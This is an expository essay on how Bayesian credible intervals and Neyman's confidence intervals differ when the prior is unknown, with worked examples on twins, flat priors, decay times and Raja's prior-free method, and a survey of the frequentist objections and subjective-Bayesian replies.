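# Bayesian Intervals with an Unknown Prior: The Frequentist Objections and the Bayesian Replies

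## How Bayesian and confidence intervals are made

When physicists measure a mass, they usually report a range as well as a best estimate, because the same apparatus would have produced somewhat different data on another day. Statisticians have two main ways to calculate the range. One produces a Bayesian interval, or credible interval, using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities that was published in 1763, after Thomas Bayes had died. The other produces a confidence interval and is based on work by Jerzy Neyman in the 1930s.

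Bayesian intervals require a prior distribution, which Neyman's confidence intervals do not. The prior assigns probabilities to the possible values of the quantity before the new data come in. Often nobody knows what the prior should be, and statisticians have long disagreed about whether anyone may use Bayes' theorem in such cases, but people still do. Bradley Efron, who had just edited an applied statistics journal, estimated in *Bayes' Theorem in the 21st Century* (2013) that perhaps a quarter of the journal's papers used the theorem, almost all of them without real prior information.

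### A case where the prior is known

Efron's standard example has a prior that nobody disputes. A physicist learned from a scan that she was expecting twin boys and asked what the chances were that they were identical. Her doctor had told her that one third of twin births are identical and two thirds fraternal. Identical twins always share a sex, so half of identical pairs are two boys. Fraternal twins match only half the time, so a quarter of fraternal pairs are two boys. In 600 twin births the expected numbers are:

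| | Two boys | Two girls | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (200 births) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Fraternal (400 births) | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The scan puts the physicist in the left-hand column, where 100 of the 200 pairs are identical. The odds are even. Bayes' theorem reaches the same answer without the table:

P(identical | two boys) = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

The vertical bar means "given". (The twins turned out to be fraternal.)

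Without the doctor, someone has to guess the share of identical twins. If the guess is q instead of one third, the formula becomes 2q/(1 + q). A guess of one half gives two thirds, one tenth gives 18%, and nine tenths gives 95%. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but a single scan provides very little evidence about which q is right.

Efron also arrives at two thirds using a method he attributes to Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who found the theorem independently. Laplace would have treated the unknown share, q, as equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one. For one pair of twins, only the average of q matters, and that average is one half. Efron's earlier account in *A 250-Year Argument* (2012) gives 61.4% instead, which comes from averaging 2q/(1 + q) evenly over all values of q. That calculation ignores the fact that two babies of the same sex are mild evidence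 for a larger q. Adjusting the weights on q for this evidence gives two thirds.

Efron notes elsewhere that even the doctor's version assumes the doctor's figure is accurate and relevant to this couple.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

The twins problem, like any measurement, has a parameter θ, data y, and a statistical model f(y; θ). The parameter is the fixed quantity that the experimenter wants to know, which here is either "identical" or "fraternal". The model gives the probability of each possible result for each value of θ.

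The likelihood L(θ) is the model with the observed data filled in and θ left to vary. For the twins, it is 1/2 for identical and 1/4 for fraternal. These values do not have to add up to one, because a likelihood is not a probability distribution over θ. Cousins (2020) stresses this point in *What is the likelihood function*, a short guide for particle physicists, and notes that Ronald Fisher introduced the term in the 1920s to distinguish likelihood from probability.

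To get from a likelihood to probabilities for θ, one has to multiply by a prior, π(θ):

π(θ | y) = c × π(θ) × L(θ)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. The constant c makes the total probability one. A 95% credible interval is any range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Many ranges do, so the experimenter also needs a convention for choosing one, usually to leave 2.5% of the probability on each side.

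### One measurement, two intervals

Suppose an instrument returns a single reading y, which follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The reading is 5.

The credible interval here uses a flat prior, in which π(θ) is the same constant for every real θ. This prior is improper, meaning that its total mass is infinite, so it is not strictly a probability distribution. The posterior can still be calculated because the constant is absorbed into c. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−(y − θ)²/2), which as a function of θ is a bell curve centred on y. The posterior is therefore normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the interval is 5 ± 1.96, or 3.04 to 6.96.

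The confidence interval starts from an assumed true value of θ. Readings y will fall within 1.96 of that value in 95% of repetitions. Since y lies within 1.96 of θ exactly when θ lies within 1.96 of y, the range y ± 1.96 will contain θ in 95% of repetitions. This argument holds for any value of θ and uses no prior.

In more complicated problems, we apply the same reasoning to each candidate θ separately. For each candidate, we choose a set of results that has 95% probability if that candidate is true, and we keep the candidate if its set includes the actual reading. With a reading of 5, we drop 3, because its set runs only from 1.04 to 4.96, but we keep 3.1. The candidates we keep run from 3.04 to 6.96.

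The two methods give the same interval, but the 95% means something different in each. In the credible interval, the endpoints are fixed because the data are in, and θ lies between 3.04 and 6.96 with probability 0.95, given this reading and this prior. In the confidence interval, θ is fixed and the endpoints vary from one reading to the next, so the 95% describes the procedure. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman (1937) asked whether the stated probability can be attached to a particular interval, say 1 to 2, once it has been calculated. He replied that the answer was "obviously in the negative", since the interval either contains the true value or does not.

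The property Neyman guaranteed is now called coverage, the share of repeated experiments, at a fixed true value, in which the interval contains that value. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure with coverage of at least 95% whatever the true value is. The requirement is "at least" rather than "exactly" because some data are whole-number counts. With counts, the marked-off sets can seldom hold exactly 95% of the probability, and the usual convention is to include more rather than less.

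The repetitions can be different experiments. Neyman pictured a statistician who handles a thousand unrelated problems at the 99% level and is right in about 990 of them. Cousins suggests that physicists could in principle check this in the *Review of Particle Physics*, though it lists enough incompatible measurements to show that real experiments fall short of the ideal.

A Bayesian interval also has a coverage, since coverage depends only on where the endpoints fall. With the flat prior in this example, the coverage is 95% for every θ, because the Bayesian interval is the same as the confidence interval. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, shows that the match holds at every probability level and for any model in which the reading is θ plus an error whose distribution does not depend on θ. Dennis Lindley proved in 1958 that, for a single reading and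 a single parameter, the two calculations agree only in models of this kind or in models that a change of scale converts to this kind.

With a different prior, the two intervals no longer match. Suppose the experimenter had good reason to think θ was near zero, and expressed this as a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The same reading of 5 then gives a posterior with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.71. The credible interval becomes 1.11 to 3.89, while the confidence interval does not change.

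### Two readings of probability

The two meanings of "95%" come from two views of what a probability is. On the frequency view, it is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of repetitions. On the other view, it is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a particular person expects something to be true. The frequency view defines no probability where there is no long run. The Particle Data Group, which publishes physicists' standard reference tables, accordingly notes that frequentist statistics defines no probability for the value of a parameter. Degrees of belief apply more widely, as in Cousins's example of the chance that the first person on Mars returns to Earth alive.

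Frequentists and Bayesians can both use Bayes' theorem, because it follows from the rules that any probability obeys. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (Cousins 2018) applies it once with frequentist probability and once with Bayesian probability. In the frequentist example, a detector tags jets, which are sprays of particles, as coming from a bottom quark. Physicists have measured how often it tags the right jets and how often it tags the wrong ones. To calculate what fraction of the tagged jets really come from bottom quarks, they also need to know what fraction of all jets do. That fraction is a prior, and it is an ordinary frequency. When values of θ really arise with frequencies π(θ), Fraser describes the posterior as the distribution of θ among the cases whose data are close to those observed.

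To illustrate probability as degree of belief, Cousins takes a theory that predicts an average of 3.0 events in an experiment where a false theory would produce none. The experiment records no events, which would happen about 5% of the time if the theory were true. The probability that the theory is true also depends on the probability p assigned to it beforehand. Bayes' theorem gives 0.05p/(1 − 0.95p), not the 5% that many people would like to conclude. A person who began 99% sure is still 83% sure, while one who began at even odds drops to just under 5%. The probability p can only be a belief, because there is no population of universes in which to count how often the theory holds.

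### Flat on one scale is not flat on another

A flat prior looks like a way of staying neutral when p or π(θ) is missing. The trouble is that a parameter can usually be written in several ways. One physicist works with a particle's mass, another with the square of the mass; one quotes a lifetime, another a decay rate. Let φ be a new version of θ, either rising or falling steadily as θ rises. Its density is then

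π(φ) = π(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

The last factor measures how much the change of scale stretches or squeezes each small interval of θ, and it keeps the probability of any range the same on both scales. It can also make a flat prior uneven. Suppose a mass m lies somewhere between 0 and 10 units. If the prior is flat in m, the chance that m is below 5 is one half. If the prior is instead flat in m², which runs from 0 to 100, that chance is one quarter, because m is below 5 when m² is below 25. In terms of m, the density of this second prior rises in proportion to m.

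Likelihoods have no such factor, because the probability of the data is the same whether one writes the parameter as m = 3 or m² = 9. Two people with the same data and model will therefore get different posteriors if one chooses a prior that is flat in m and the other chooses one that is flat in m².

The effect can be large. In the earlier example with a reading of 5, a prior that is flat in φ = e^θ instead of in θ is proportional to e^θ on the θ scale. Multiplying it by the likelihood moves the posterior up by exactly one standard deviation, so the 95% credible interval becomes 4.04 to 7.96. Used repeatedly, this method has coverage of about 83%.

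The answer in the twins example also depends on the scale on which the prior is flat. A prior flat in the share q gives two thirds, as before. A prior flat in the square root of q gives q an average of one third, so the answer is one half, which matches the answer from the doctor's figure by coincidence. Efron traces the general complaint about flat priors to John Venn in the 1870s, and after him to Keynes and Fisher.

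Every continuous prior is flat on some scale, so flatness alone cannot determine which prior to use. As Cousins points out, choosing a prior amounts to choosing the scale on which it is flat. The section on default priors covers the rules for choosing that scale, by Harold Jeffreys and others.

### What "unknown prior" can mean

People who say that the prior is unknown may be describing quite different situations.

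There may be a real frequency distribution that nobody has measured. This is the case for the physicist without her doctor and for the team that does not know what share of its jets come from bottom quarks. More data of the right kind would let them measure the distribution.

In other cases, there may be no distribution to measure. A constant of nature has one value, so no survey could find out how often it takes others. Neyman thought this case was much more common, and gave it as one reason for saying that Bayes' theorem seldom applies.

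Someone who treats probability as belief can accept that no frequencies exist and still have a prior, but may be unable to state it. In *The Bayes wars in Science*, a reply to Efron, the physicist Ted Bunn (2013) argued that Laplace's flat prior for the share of twins who are identical would have been correct if every value would have surprised Laplace equally little, and wrong if he had met more fraternal twins than identical ones. Few people can report their expectations that exactly, and those who can may disagree.

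The formula for a default prior is known, because the experimenter adopts it by convention from a rule. But the prior represents neither a frequency nor anybody's belief, so it remains an open question what the resulting probability describes. The terminology adds to the confusion, since many statisticians call default priors "objective", while Fraser would reserve that word for a prior that describes a known physical source.

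A prior's formula alone does not show why it was chosen. The flat prior behind 5 ± 1.96 could be a rough description of how such quantities vary across many experiments, a statement that the experimenter would find no value more surprising than another, or just the usual choice for a measurement with bell-curve error. The interval is 3.04 to 6.96 in each case.

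## The argument that Bayes' theorem is misapplied

Frequentist critics accept Bayes' theorem as mathematics but object to its use where its conditions do not hold. Similarly, someone who applies Pythagoras's theorem to a triangle without a right angle can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong length.

Part of the confusion comes from the term "Bayes' rule". Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) point out in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* that it can mean either the formula or a policy of using the formula to revise one's prior beliefs whenever new data come in. A frequentist can use the formula for twins and tagged jets and still reject the policy.

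Bayes' theorem works for continuous measurements, even though each exact value has probability zero. Mosegaard and Curtis argued in a 2024 preprint that it fails for them, because conditioning on an exact reading, such as 5, seems to mean dividing zero by zero. Yan and colleagues reply that we instead work out the posterior for every possible reading and then substitute the one we got. Conditioning on a small interval around 5 and shrinking it gives the same result, provided the densities are continuous. In their example, y is the wait for a bus and θ is the unknown rate of arrival. The prior is 4θe^(−2θ) and the likelihood is θe^(−θy), so the posterior is proportional to θ²e^(−(2+y)θ) for each y. This example supplies the prior, so it does not address the serious objections, which concern problems where no prior is given.

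### Neyman on unknown constants

Neyman's version of the objection starts from the definition of probability in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*. He takes a set of cases and a rule for measuring the size of any part of the set. The probability of a property is the size of the part that has the property, divided by the size of the whole set. A random variable is a number that differs from case to case, and a constant is the same in every case.

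Without such a rule, a question about probability has no single answer. Neyman illustrates this with an old puzzle about chords, the straight lines that join two points on a circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord is longer than the radius. If we choose a direction and then a distance from the centre, with all distances equally likely, the probability is 87%. If we choose the two endpoints at random on the circumference, it is 67%. Neyman held that both answers are correct because they belong to different experiments.

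He then considers the 1000th decimal of π. Nobody had calculated it in 1937 (it is 9), but it was not a random variable in his sense, because its value did not depend on the result of any experiment. He treats the average income of people living in London in 1935 the same way. The probability that it was between £100 and £300 is either 0 or 1, and the only way to learn which is to find out the average. But a digit picked at random from the expansion of π varies from one draw to the next, so probabilities between 0 and 1 make sense for it.

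Applied to Bayes' theorem, the argument runs as follows:

1. A probability is the share of a set of cases in which something holds.
2. A constant of nature has the same value in every case.
3. The statement that the constant lies between two given numbers therefore holds in all cases or in none, and its probability is 1 or 0.
4. Bayes' theorem spreads the posterior over a range of values only if the prior already covers a range.

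The theorem therefore cannot assign a constant a 95% probability of lying in any interval. The only prior that fits the definition puts all its mass on the true value. Applying the theorem to that prior leaves it unchanged, and nobody could specify it without already knowing that value.

Frosini (2008), in *On Some Counter-Counter-Examples About Classical Inference*, makes the same point more briefly when he says that many people "wish to treat a constant like a constant". He imagines a box of tokens of two kinds, A and B, filled by an unknown process. The share of A tokens in this box is a constant. Frosini has no objection to anyone guessing at it for private purposes, but he thinks a scientist reporting to other scientists should either rely on the sample alone or offer a prior that they would have reason to accept.

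Neyman had a second reason for thinking that Bayes' theorem seldom applies. Some parameters do vary from case to case, but their distribution is usually unknown, and then the formula cannot be used "because of the lack of the necessary data". This is a weaker objection than the first. When nobody has measured the share of jets that come from bottom quarks, physicists cannot yet calculate the right posterior, but it still exists, whereas a constant has no such posterior.

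People had tried to get round both difficulties by using a flat prior in place of the missing one. Neyman's objection amounts to a test in which we repeat the experiment many times and keep only the repetitions that gave exactly the observed data. If the posterior were a probability distribution in his sense, a 95% interval would contain the parameter in about 95% of the repetitions we kept. An invented prior does not guarantee this. If the parameter is a constant, the share must be 0 or 100%. In the earlier example, every repetition with a reading of 5 gives the same interval, 3.04 to 6.96, which either contains θ or does not. A confidence interval would fail the same test, which is why Neyman attached his 95% to the procedure and not to the result.

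Still, Neyman called the flat prior "perfectly justifiable" under certain other theories of probability, such as that of Harold Jeffreys, who communicated Neyman's paper to the Royal Society. In a footnote, Neyman compared the rival theories to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry. He held that each is legitimate if its axioms are consistent, and that in theoretical work the choice between them is a matter of taste.

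### Fraser on the missing input

Fraser's objection does not depend on the second step of Neyman's argument, because Fraser accepts that a quantity can have a definite but hidden value and still have a probability distribution. If a random process produced the value and the value then produced the data, the posterior describes, as before, how the hidden values are distributed among repetitions whose data match ours. For example, a die that has landed under a cup shows one particular face, but we can still say what share of such throws show a six.

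For Fraser, the trouble lies in what goes into the calculation. The formula for conditional probability takes two distributions, one for the hidden value and one for the data given that value, and returns a third. If the first two describe real frequencies, so does the third. If someone has made up one of the inputs, then in Fraser's words the lemma "says nothing, and produces no probabilities". (The lemma is the formula.)

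In the jet example, suppose a detector tags 70% of bottom-quark jets and 2% of all others. If 1% of all jets come from bottom quarks, then 26% of the tagged jets do. If the overall share is 10%, the share among tagged jets is 80%. A physicist who has no idea of the overall share and puts in 10% because it is a round number gets 80% from the theorem, but that result is also a guess.

Fraser traces the habit back to Bayes. To explain his problem, Bayes described a ball thrown onto a level table so that it was equally likely to stop anywhere, so the flat prior described a physical process. He then applied the same calculation to problems in which no such process had produced the parameter. Fraser remarks that such a use of analogy would normally be considered wrong in science, but he allows that workable methods were badly needed at the time.

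Fraser's argument shows that an interval cannot get its 95% from Bayes' theorem if the prior is invented. In that sense the formula "produces no probabilities", but the 95% may still be right for some other reason, and the argument does not settle whether the interval is any good. With the reading of 5, for instance, Neyman's method gave the same interval as the flat prior. Fraser himself says that other theory may supply what the formula does not, and he has the theory of confidence intervals in mind.

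### Robert's reply and Fraser's rejoinder

The journal that published Fraser's paper also printed several responses, the most hostile by the Bayesian statistician Christian Robert. In *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, Robert (2011) agrees that the parameter behind the data is fixed and unknown, but denies that a prior makes any claim about where the parameter came from. A prior has "nothing to do with 'reality'", he writes, and is "a reference measure that is necessary for making probability statements". A measure here assigns weights to sets of values. On this view, Fraser's question of how a probability can attach to a hidden constant does not arise, nor does the question of where the prior comes from.

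Robert also rejects Fraser's picture of a parameter that comes first and data that come second. The joint distribution can be written as prior times likelihood or as the overall distribution of the data times the posterior, and the two are equally valid in probability theory. He adds that Fraser's repetitions are the starting point of a standard method, approximate Bayesian computation, in which a computer draws values from the prior, simulates data for each, and keeps the values whose simulated data match the real data. The procedure is the same whether the prior is invented or real. That supports Robert's claim that the calculation is sound in either case, but it does not answer Fraser, who wanted a reason to think that the simulated parameters resemble the actual ones.

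Robert says that Bayesians never promised their intervals would be right with a particular frequency. A credible interval is correct with respect to the posterior it comes from. He calls the match with confidence intervals in problems like the reading of 5 a coincidence "on which one should not build sand castles".

In *Rejoinder*, Fraser (2011) accepts some of Robert's corrections about what Bayes did and did not write, but maintains his main point that "adding something arbitrary gives something arbitrary". He thinks a mathematician from outside the field would ask how anyone could make up a missing premise and still expect the conclusion to hold.

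He also proposes a check in which an imaginary oracle sees the data and the true parameter in every problem statisticians ever work on, and counts how often their statements are true. Confidence statements at the 95% level will be true 95% of the time. 95% Bayesian statements will be too if the true values follow the prior, but generally not otherwise.

The gap can be large, as it is for the earlier experimenter who expected θ to be near zero. With that experimenter's prior, the 95% interval after a reading of y is y/2 ± 1.39. If the true values over many problems follow the prior, 95% of these intervals contain the true value. If the true values are spread three times as widely, only 62% do. The confidence interval, y ± 1.96, contains the true value 95% of the time in both cases, but it is wider. An accurate prior therefore gives the experimenter a narrower interval that is right just as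 often.

Robert's position is consistent, but if a 95% credible interval has no guaranteed frequency of coverage, readers should not expect 95% of such intervals to contain the true value, and many surely do expect it. Calling the prior a reference measure also does not determine which prior to use. In the twins problem, one flat prior gave two thirds and another gave one half, and both are reference measures.

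The oracle does not fully resolve the dispute in Fraser's favor either. When the parameter is a constant of nature, the oracle's long list consists of problems about other constants, and the spread of their true values need not be relevant to the constant being estimated. Robert could reply that he never meant his prior to describe such a list.

Martin (2025) takes a third position in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, accepting Fraser's complaint and trying to fix the problem it raises. He quotes the remark about the missing premise with approval, and agrees that a posterior from a default prior cannot be an update of anyone's beliefs if there were no beliefs to update. But he thinks the posterior could still be meaningful if it were reliable, in the sense that it seldom gives a high probability to something false or a low probability to something true.

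Martin therefore begins with reliability and leaves out the prior. In the example with a reading of 5, he would score each candidate θ by the probability, if that θ were true, of a reading at least as far from θ as 5 is. The value 3 scores 4.6% and 3.1 scores 5.7%. Keeping every candidate that scores at least 5% again gives 3.04 to 6.96. Martin then looks for a probability distribution that fits the scores, and in this problem he gets the same bell curve as the flat prior gives. The curve now comes from a requirement about errors, so Fraser's objection no longer applies to it. Martin stresses that the distribution keeps only some of the reliability of the scores.

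### Raja's attempt to do without a prior

Rajendran Raja, a physicist at Fermilab, went further than Neyman or Fraser. He argued that the quantity people take for a prior distribution is really a single number that can be calculated from the data. *A Measure of the Goodness of Fit in Unbinned Likelihood Fits* (Raja, 2004), subtitled "End of Bayesianism?", introduced the idea. *A General Theory of Goodness of Fit in Likelihood Fits* (Raja, 2005) gives a fuller derivation.

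Raja had started with a different problem. Physicists often fit a curve to data by choosing the parameter value with the highest likelihood. This gives the best curve of its kind but does not show whether that curve fits well. Raja estimated the density of the data directly, by replacing each data point with a small bump and adding up the bumps. He then compared the likelihood of the best curve with that of this estimate. In one simulation he hid 85 stray events among 1,000 that followed an exponential curve. His method flagged the misfit at three standard deviations, while the usual test on binned data showed nothing unusual. This part of the work does not involve a prior, and the problems described below do not affect it.

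The density of the data also appears in Bayes' theorem. If g(y) is the density with which repetitions of the experiment would produce the data y, we can write the theorem as

π(θ | y) × g(y) = π(θ) × L(θ)

Bayesians usually treat g(y) as the constant that normalizes the posterior. Raja proposed treating it as a quantity that the experiment measures. L(θ) and g(y) would then both be known, and π(θ) would be the unknown to solve for.

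He first shows that π(θ) cannot be a prior in the usual sense. If we average the posteriors from many repetitions of an experiment, we should get π(θ) back. With a large number n of observations in each repetition, every posterior is a narrow spike close to the true value, so the average is narrow too. π(θ) therefore gets narrower as n increases. But a prior is supposed to be fixed before the data arrive, and cannot depend on the number of observations.

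Raja then looks for a distribution that does narrow in this way and chooses the distribution of best estimates over repeated experiments. In his example, each experiment consists of weighing a 50-gram object 100 times on a scale with a standard error of 5 grams. Over 1,000 simulated experiments, the best estimates had a standard deviation of 0.495 grams, close to the expected 5/√100 = 0.5. The standard deviation would have been smaller with more weighings per experiment.

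He takes the peak of this distribution to be at the true value. Since nobody knows the true value, nobody knows where to place the peak, and so he calls the distribution an "unknown concomitant". We can still ask what follows from each possible placement. Suppose the true value is 49 grams. Then we slide the distribution along until its peak is at 49, and the factor that enters Bayes' theorem is the height of the peak, H. If we suppose instead that the true value is 51, we slide the peak to 51, and the factor is again H. In this way the unknown function π(θ) turns into one number:

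π(θ | y) = L(θ) × H / g(y)

The posterior has to add up to one, which fixes H as g(y) divided by the integral of the likelihood. Substituting this into the equation gives

π(θ | y) = L(θ) / ∫ L(θ′) dθ′

The result is the likelihood divided by its own integral. The density of the data, which was meant to be the new second input, cancels out. It affects the value of H but not the interval.

A flat prior also produces this formula. Raja expected the comparison and denied that the two theories were equivalent. He argued that a Bayesian prior does not depend on n, whereas his distribution of best estimates does. He added that users of his method do not have to answer the question "Flat in what variable?", because they test one hypothesis after another and it does not matter how densely they space the hypotheses.

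### Two decay times

We can test that claim on a type of data that Raja uses himself. Unstable particles decay after random times. If the mean lifetime is τ, the density of a decay time t is (1/τ)e^(−t/τ). Physicists also describe the same particles by their decay rate, λ = 1/τ. Suppose that an experiment records two decays, and that the two times add up to 2 microseconds. The likelihood is

L = λ²e^(−2λ) = e^(−2/τ)/τ²

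It is highest at a lifetime of 1 microsecond, which is the same as a rate of 1 per microsecond. So far the choice of scale makes no difference.

To get Raja's posterior, we have to divide by an integral over either the lifetime τ or the rate λ. The integral over lifetimes is 1/2, so the posterior is 2e^(−2/τ)/τ². The probability that the rate is below x is then 1 − e^(−2x), so the median rate is 0.35. The integral over rates is 1/4, so the posterior is 4λ²e^(−2λ), and the median rate is 1.34. The third row of the table gives the results for Neyman's method, where the middle value is the end of a one-sided 50% confidence interval.

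| Method | Middle value of the rate | 95% interval for the rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood divided by its integral over lifetimes | 0.35 | 0.01 to 1.84 | 88% |
| Likelihood divided by its integral over rates | 1.34 | 0.31 to 3.61 | 87% |
| Confidence interval | 0.84 | 0.12 to 2.79 | 95% |

The first two rows use the same data and model, but a physicist who works with lifetimes would report a 14% chance that the rate is above 1, while a colleague who works with rates would report 68%. So Raja's users do have to say which variable they are integrating over. Neither version has the coverage a frequentist would ask for, although Raja describes his method as consistent with frequentist ideas.

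In 2004 Raja listed the behaviour of his distribution under a change of variable among the matters that still needed work. In a short section of the 2005 paper, he shows that his posteriors do not transform as probability densities should. A density must be multiplied by |dθ/dφ| when the variable changes from θ to φ, but his curves are multiplied only by a constant. In the decay example that constant is 2, so the curve for the rate is always twice as high as the curve for the lifetime at corresponding points. The correct factor would be 1/λ², which is 1 at a rate of 1 and 4 at a rate of one half.

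Raja did not regard this as a defect. He wrote that it was "perhaps a naive expectation" that his curves would behave like densities. He saw the curve from a single experiment as a building block for the average over many experiments, and only that average had to transform properly. If one data set gives different answers on different scales, we may treat the difference as part of the ordinary fluctuation between experiments.

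But whatever the two decay times are, the median rate from the second method is 3.86 times the median from the first. More repetitions would not average this out, because the error is always in the same direction. With only one decay the problem is worse, since the integral over lifetimes is infinite and the method gives no posterior on that scale. With many decays the difference hardly matters. For 100 decays, the two medians differ by about 2%, while the statistical uncertainty is about 10%.

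The single-experiment curves do not combine as Raja intended, either. In his weighing example, their average had a standard deviation of 0.701 grams, not 0.495. He corrected this by putting the average back into Bayes' theorem as if it were a prior, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.522, and he judged that width correct. Repeating the correction would reduce it to about 0.44, and each further round would narrow it again.

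The derivation goes wrong when it assumes that the distribution of best estimates shifts with the true value but keeps its height. This holds for the weighings, because the scale has the same error whatever the object weighs, but not for decay times. If the true lifetime is twice as long, the best estimates are spread twice as widely and the peak is half as high, so H should be proportional to 1/τ. If we multiply the likelihood by 1/τ before integrating over lifetimes, or by 1/λ before integrating over rates, the two answers agree, and both match the confidence interval in the table. But H is then a function of the parameter instead of a constant. Since it multiplies the likelihood, it is a prior, and for large samples it is close to the one Jeffreys recommended.

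Replacing the parameter with its best estimate creates a deeper problem. The best estimate is a function of the data, so once we have the data we know it exactly, and its distribution given the data is a single spike. The likelihood is the probability of the data given the true value, not the best estimate. Raja's equation combines a term about the true value with a term about the estimate, and Bayes' theorem does not relate the two in that way. If we put the true value back in both places, we return to Neyman's result that the only possible probabilities are 0 and 1.

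### What depends on the meaning of probability

The frequency and belief views of probability also give "random" two meanings. *Decision Making in Drug Development via Inference on Power* (2020) distinguishes between parameters that some process sampled from a real collection of values and parameters that people call random only because they are unknown.

If probability means frequency, the objections of Neyman and Fraser are sound. Bayes' theorem cannot ensure that a probability based on an invented prior matches any frequency, whether the parameter is constant or varies in a way nobody has measured.

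If probability can also mean degree of belief, Neyman's first step is false, and the rest of his argument fails because it depends on that step. *Bayesian Analysis* answers him directly, stating that giving a parameter a probability does not mean thinking of it as a random variable, which would be nonsense if it is a constant. Cousins lists the claim that a constant of nature cannot have a probability density among the "unsound statements" physicists should avoid. Someone who has not looked up the 1000th decimal of π can sensibly accept odds of 20 to 1 that it is a 7, even though the digit never changes. A critic can rule this out only by assuming that all probabilities are frequencies. Neyman acknowledged that he was working within one theory among several.

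Fraser's argument is harder to answer, because we can restate it in terms of belief. Bayes' theorem turns a person's prior beliefs into the posterior beliefs they ought to hold. If nobody holds the beliefs that the prior describes, then the posterior is nobody's belief either. A scientist who had an opinion about θ before the experiment can use it as the prior, and only has to answer Frosini's question of why other people should accept it. Robert's reference measure does not supply a prior belief, since by his own account it doesn't describe anything.

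## The reply that a prior states belief

Subjective Bayesians reply that the prior describes how strongly the analyst believed in each possible value of θ before seeing the data, and that there is no correct prior to discover. An analyst who knows almost nothing about θ may still know how uncertain they are about it.

*Role and meaning of subjective probability* (D'Agostini, 2000) illustrates the idea with six boxes that look the same from outside. Each holds five balls, and the number of white ones runs from zero in the first box to five in the last. Someone picks a box at random, draws a white ball and puts it back. The probability that the next ball from that box is white is now 73%, up from 50% before the first draw. But no box has 73% white balls, and over many draws the share of white balls would settle near 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The 73% describes what we know about the box, and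 it will change after the next draw.

A frequentist can answer that 73% is a frequency too, because someone chose the box at random. Subjective Bayesians do the same calculation for a constant of nature. Nobody chose the constant at random, so the prior has to come from a person.

### Bets and coherence

Subjective Bayesians measure a person's belief by the bets that person would consider fair. *Teaching statistics in the physics curriculum* gives the example of someone who considers odds of 2 to 1 in favour of an event fair and so assigns it a probability of 2/3. The bets are imaginary because what people stake in real bets also depends on how much the money matters to them.

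The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti added a condition called coherence. As D'Agostini presents it, a person who names odds must be ready to take either side of the bet, and no opponent should be able to combine bets so that this person is certain to lose. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability that two twins are identical and a 50% probability that they are fraternal. That person should be willing to pay £6 for a ticket that pays £10 if the twins are identical, and £5 for one that pays £10 if they are fraternal. The two tickets together cost £11 and always pay £10, a certain loss that the person can avoid only if the two probabilities add up to one.

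A longer version of the argument leads to Bayes' theorem. Before her scan, the physicist in Efron's example could use the doctor's figures to work out a probability of 1/3 for two boys and 1/6 for identical boys. Her probability of identical twins, given two boys, should then be 1/2. Suppose she says 2/3 instead. An opponent can offer her three bets that she considers fair:

- She pays £12 for a ticket worth £18 if the twins are identical boys. If they are not two boys, the bet is off and she gets her £12 back.
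- She receives £3 and promises to pay £18 if the twins are identical boys.
- She receives £8 and promises to pay £12 if the twins are not two boys.

She has paid £12 and received £11. If the twins are identical boys, she collects £18 and owes £18. If they are fraternal boys, no more money changes hands. Otherwise she gets £12 back and owes £12. She loses £1 whatever happens, and she can prevent this only by changing her answer to 1/2 or changing one of her other probabilities.

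The opponent places all these bets before the scan, so the argument concerns only the odds she quotes at one time. The conclusion that her degree of belief should be 1/2 after the scan also depends on her keeping to the conditional odds she named earlier. That is a reasonable assumption if the scan result is all she has learned since then.

The argument also doesn't support the doctor's figure of one third. Someone who starts with a 90% probability of identical twins, and moves to 95% after the scan, is equally coherent. An opponent who knew the birth statistics would expect to win money by betting against that person, but could not be certain of winning on any one pair of twins. Beliefs can therefore be coherent, in that they fit together, and still be badly wrong.

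In *Overcoming priors anxiety*, D'Agostini writes that the coherent bet separates "subjective" from "arbitrary", because it forces people to make the best assessment they can. Having to take either side of a bet gives people a reason to use everything they know, but a careless person can ignore half the evidence and still quote coherent odds.

### The case from scientific practice

D'Agostini (1998), in *Bayesian Reasoning versus Conventional Statistics in High Energy Physics*, argues that physicists already use probability to state belief. If you ask them for the probability that the mass of the top quark is between 170 and 180 GeV (a unit physicists use for mass), they will give a percentage rather than object that the mass is a constant.

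He compares physicists' reasoning to that of someone who sees a hunting dog in a forest. If the dog spends half its time within 100 metres of the hunter, most people would say there is a 50% chance that the hunter is within 100 metres of the dog. They would also agree that this assumes the hunter could be anywhere in the forest and the dog has no favourite direction. Physicists who read 5 ± 1.96 as a statement about θ make the same assumptions, usually without noticing the prior.

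This is good evidence of how physicists think, but Neyman would have said they were misreading their intervals. D'Agostini's better argument comes from how laboratories assess errors. He quotes the International Organization for Standardization's guide to measurement uncertainty, which allows estimates based on "scientific judgement", including experience with an instrument and the manufacturer's specifications. The guide says such estimates use probability as degree of belief.

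He also gives an example of what can happen without this kind of knowledge. Suppose you measure a page twice with a ruler and the results differ by 0.3 mm. The standard formula for small samples gives an uncertainty of about 9.5 cm at 99.9% confidence, which is implausibly large for a ruler measurement. A frequentist could avoid this result by including the known accuracy of rulers in the model, but that knowledge also has to come from outside the two readings.

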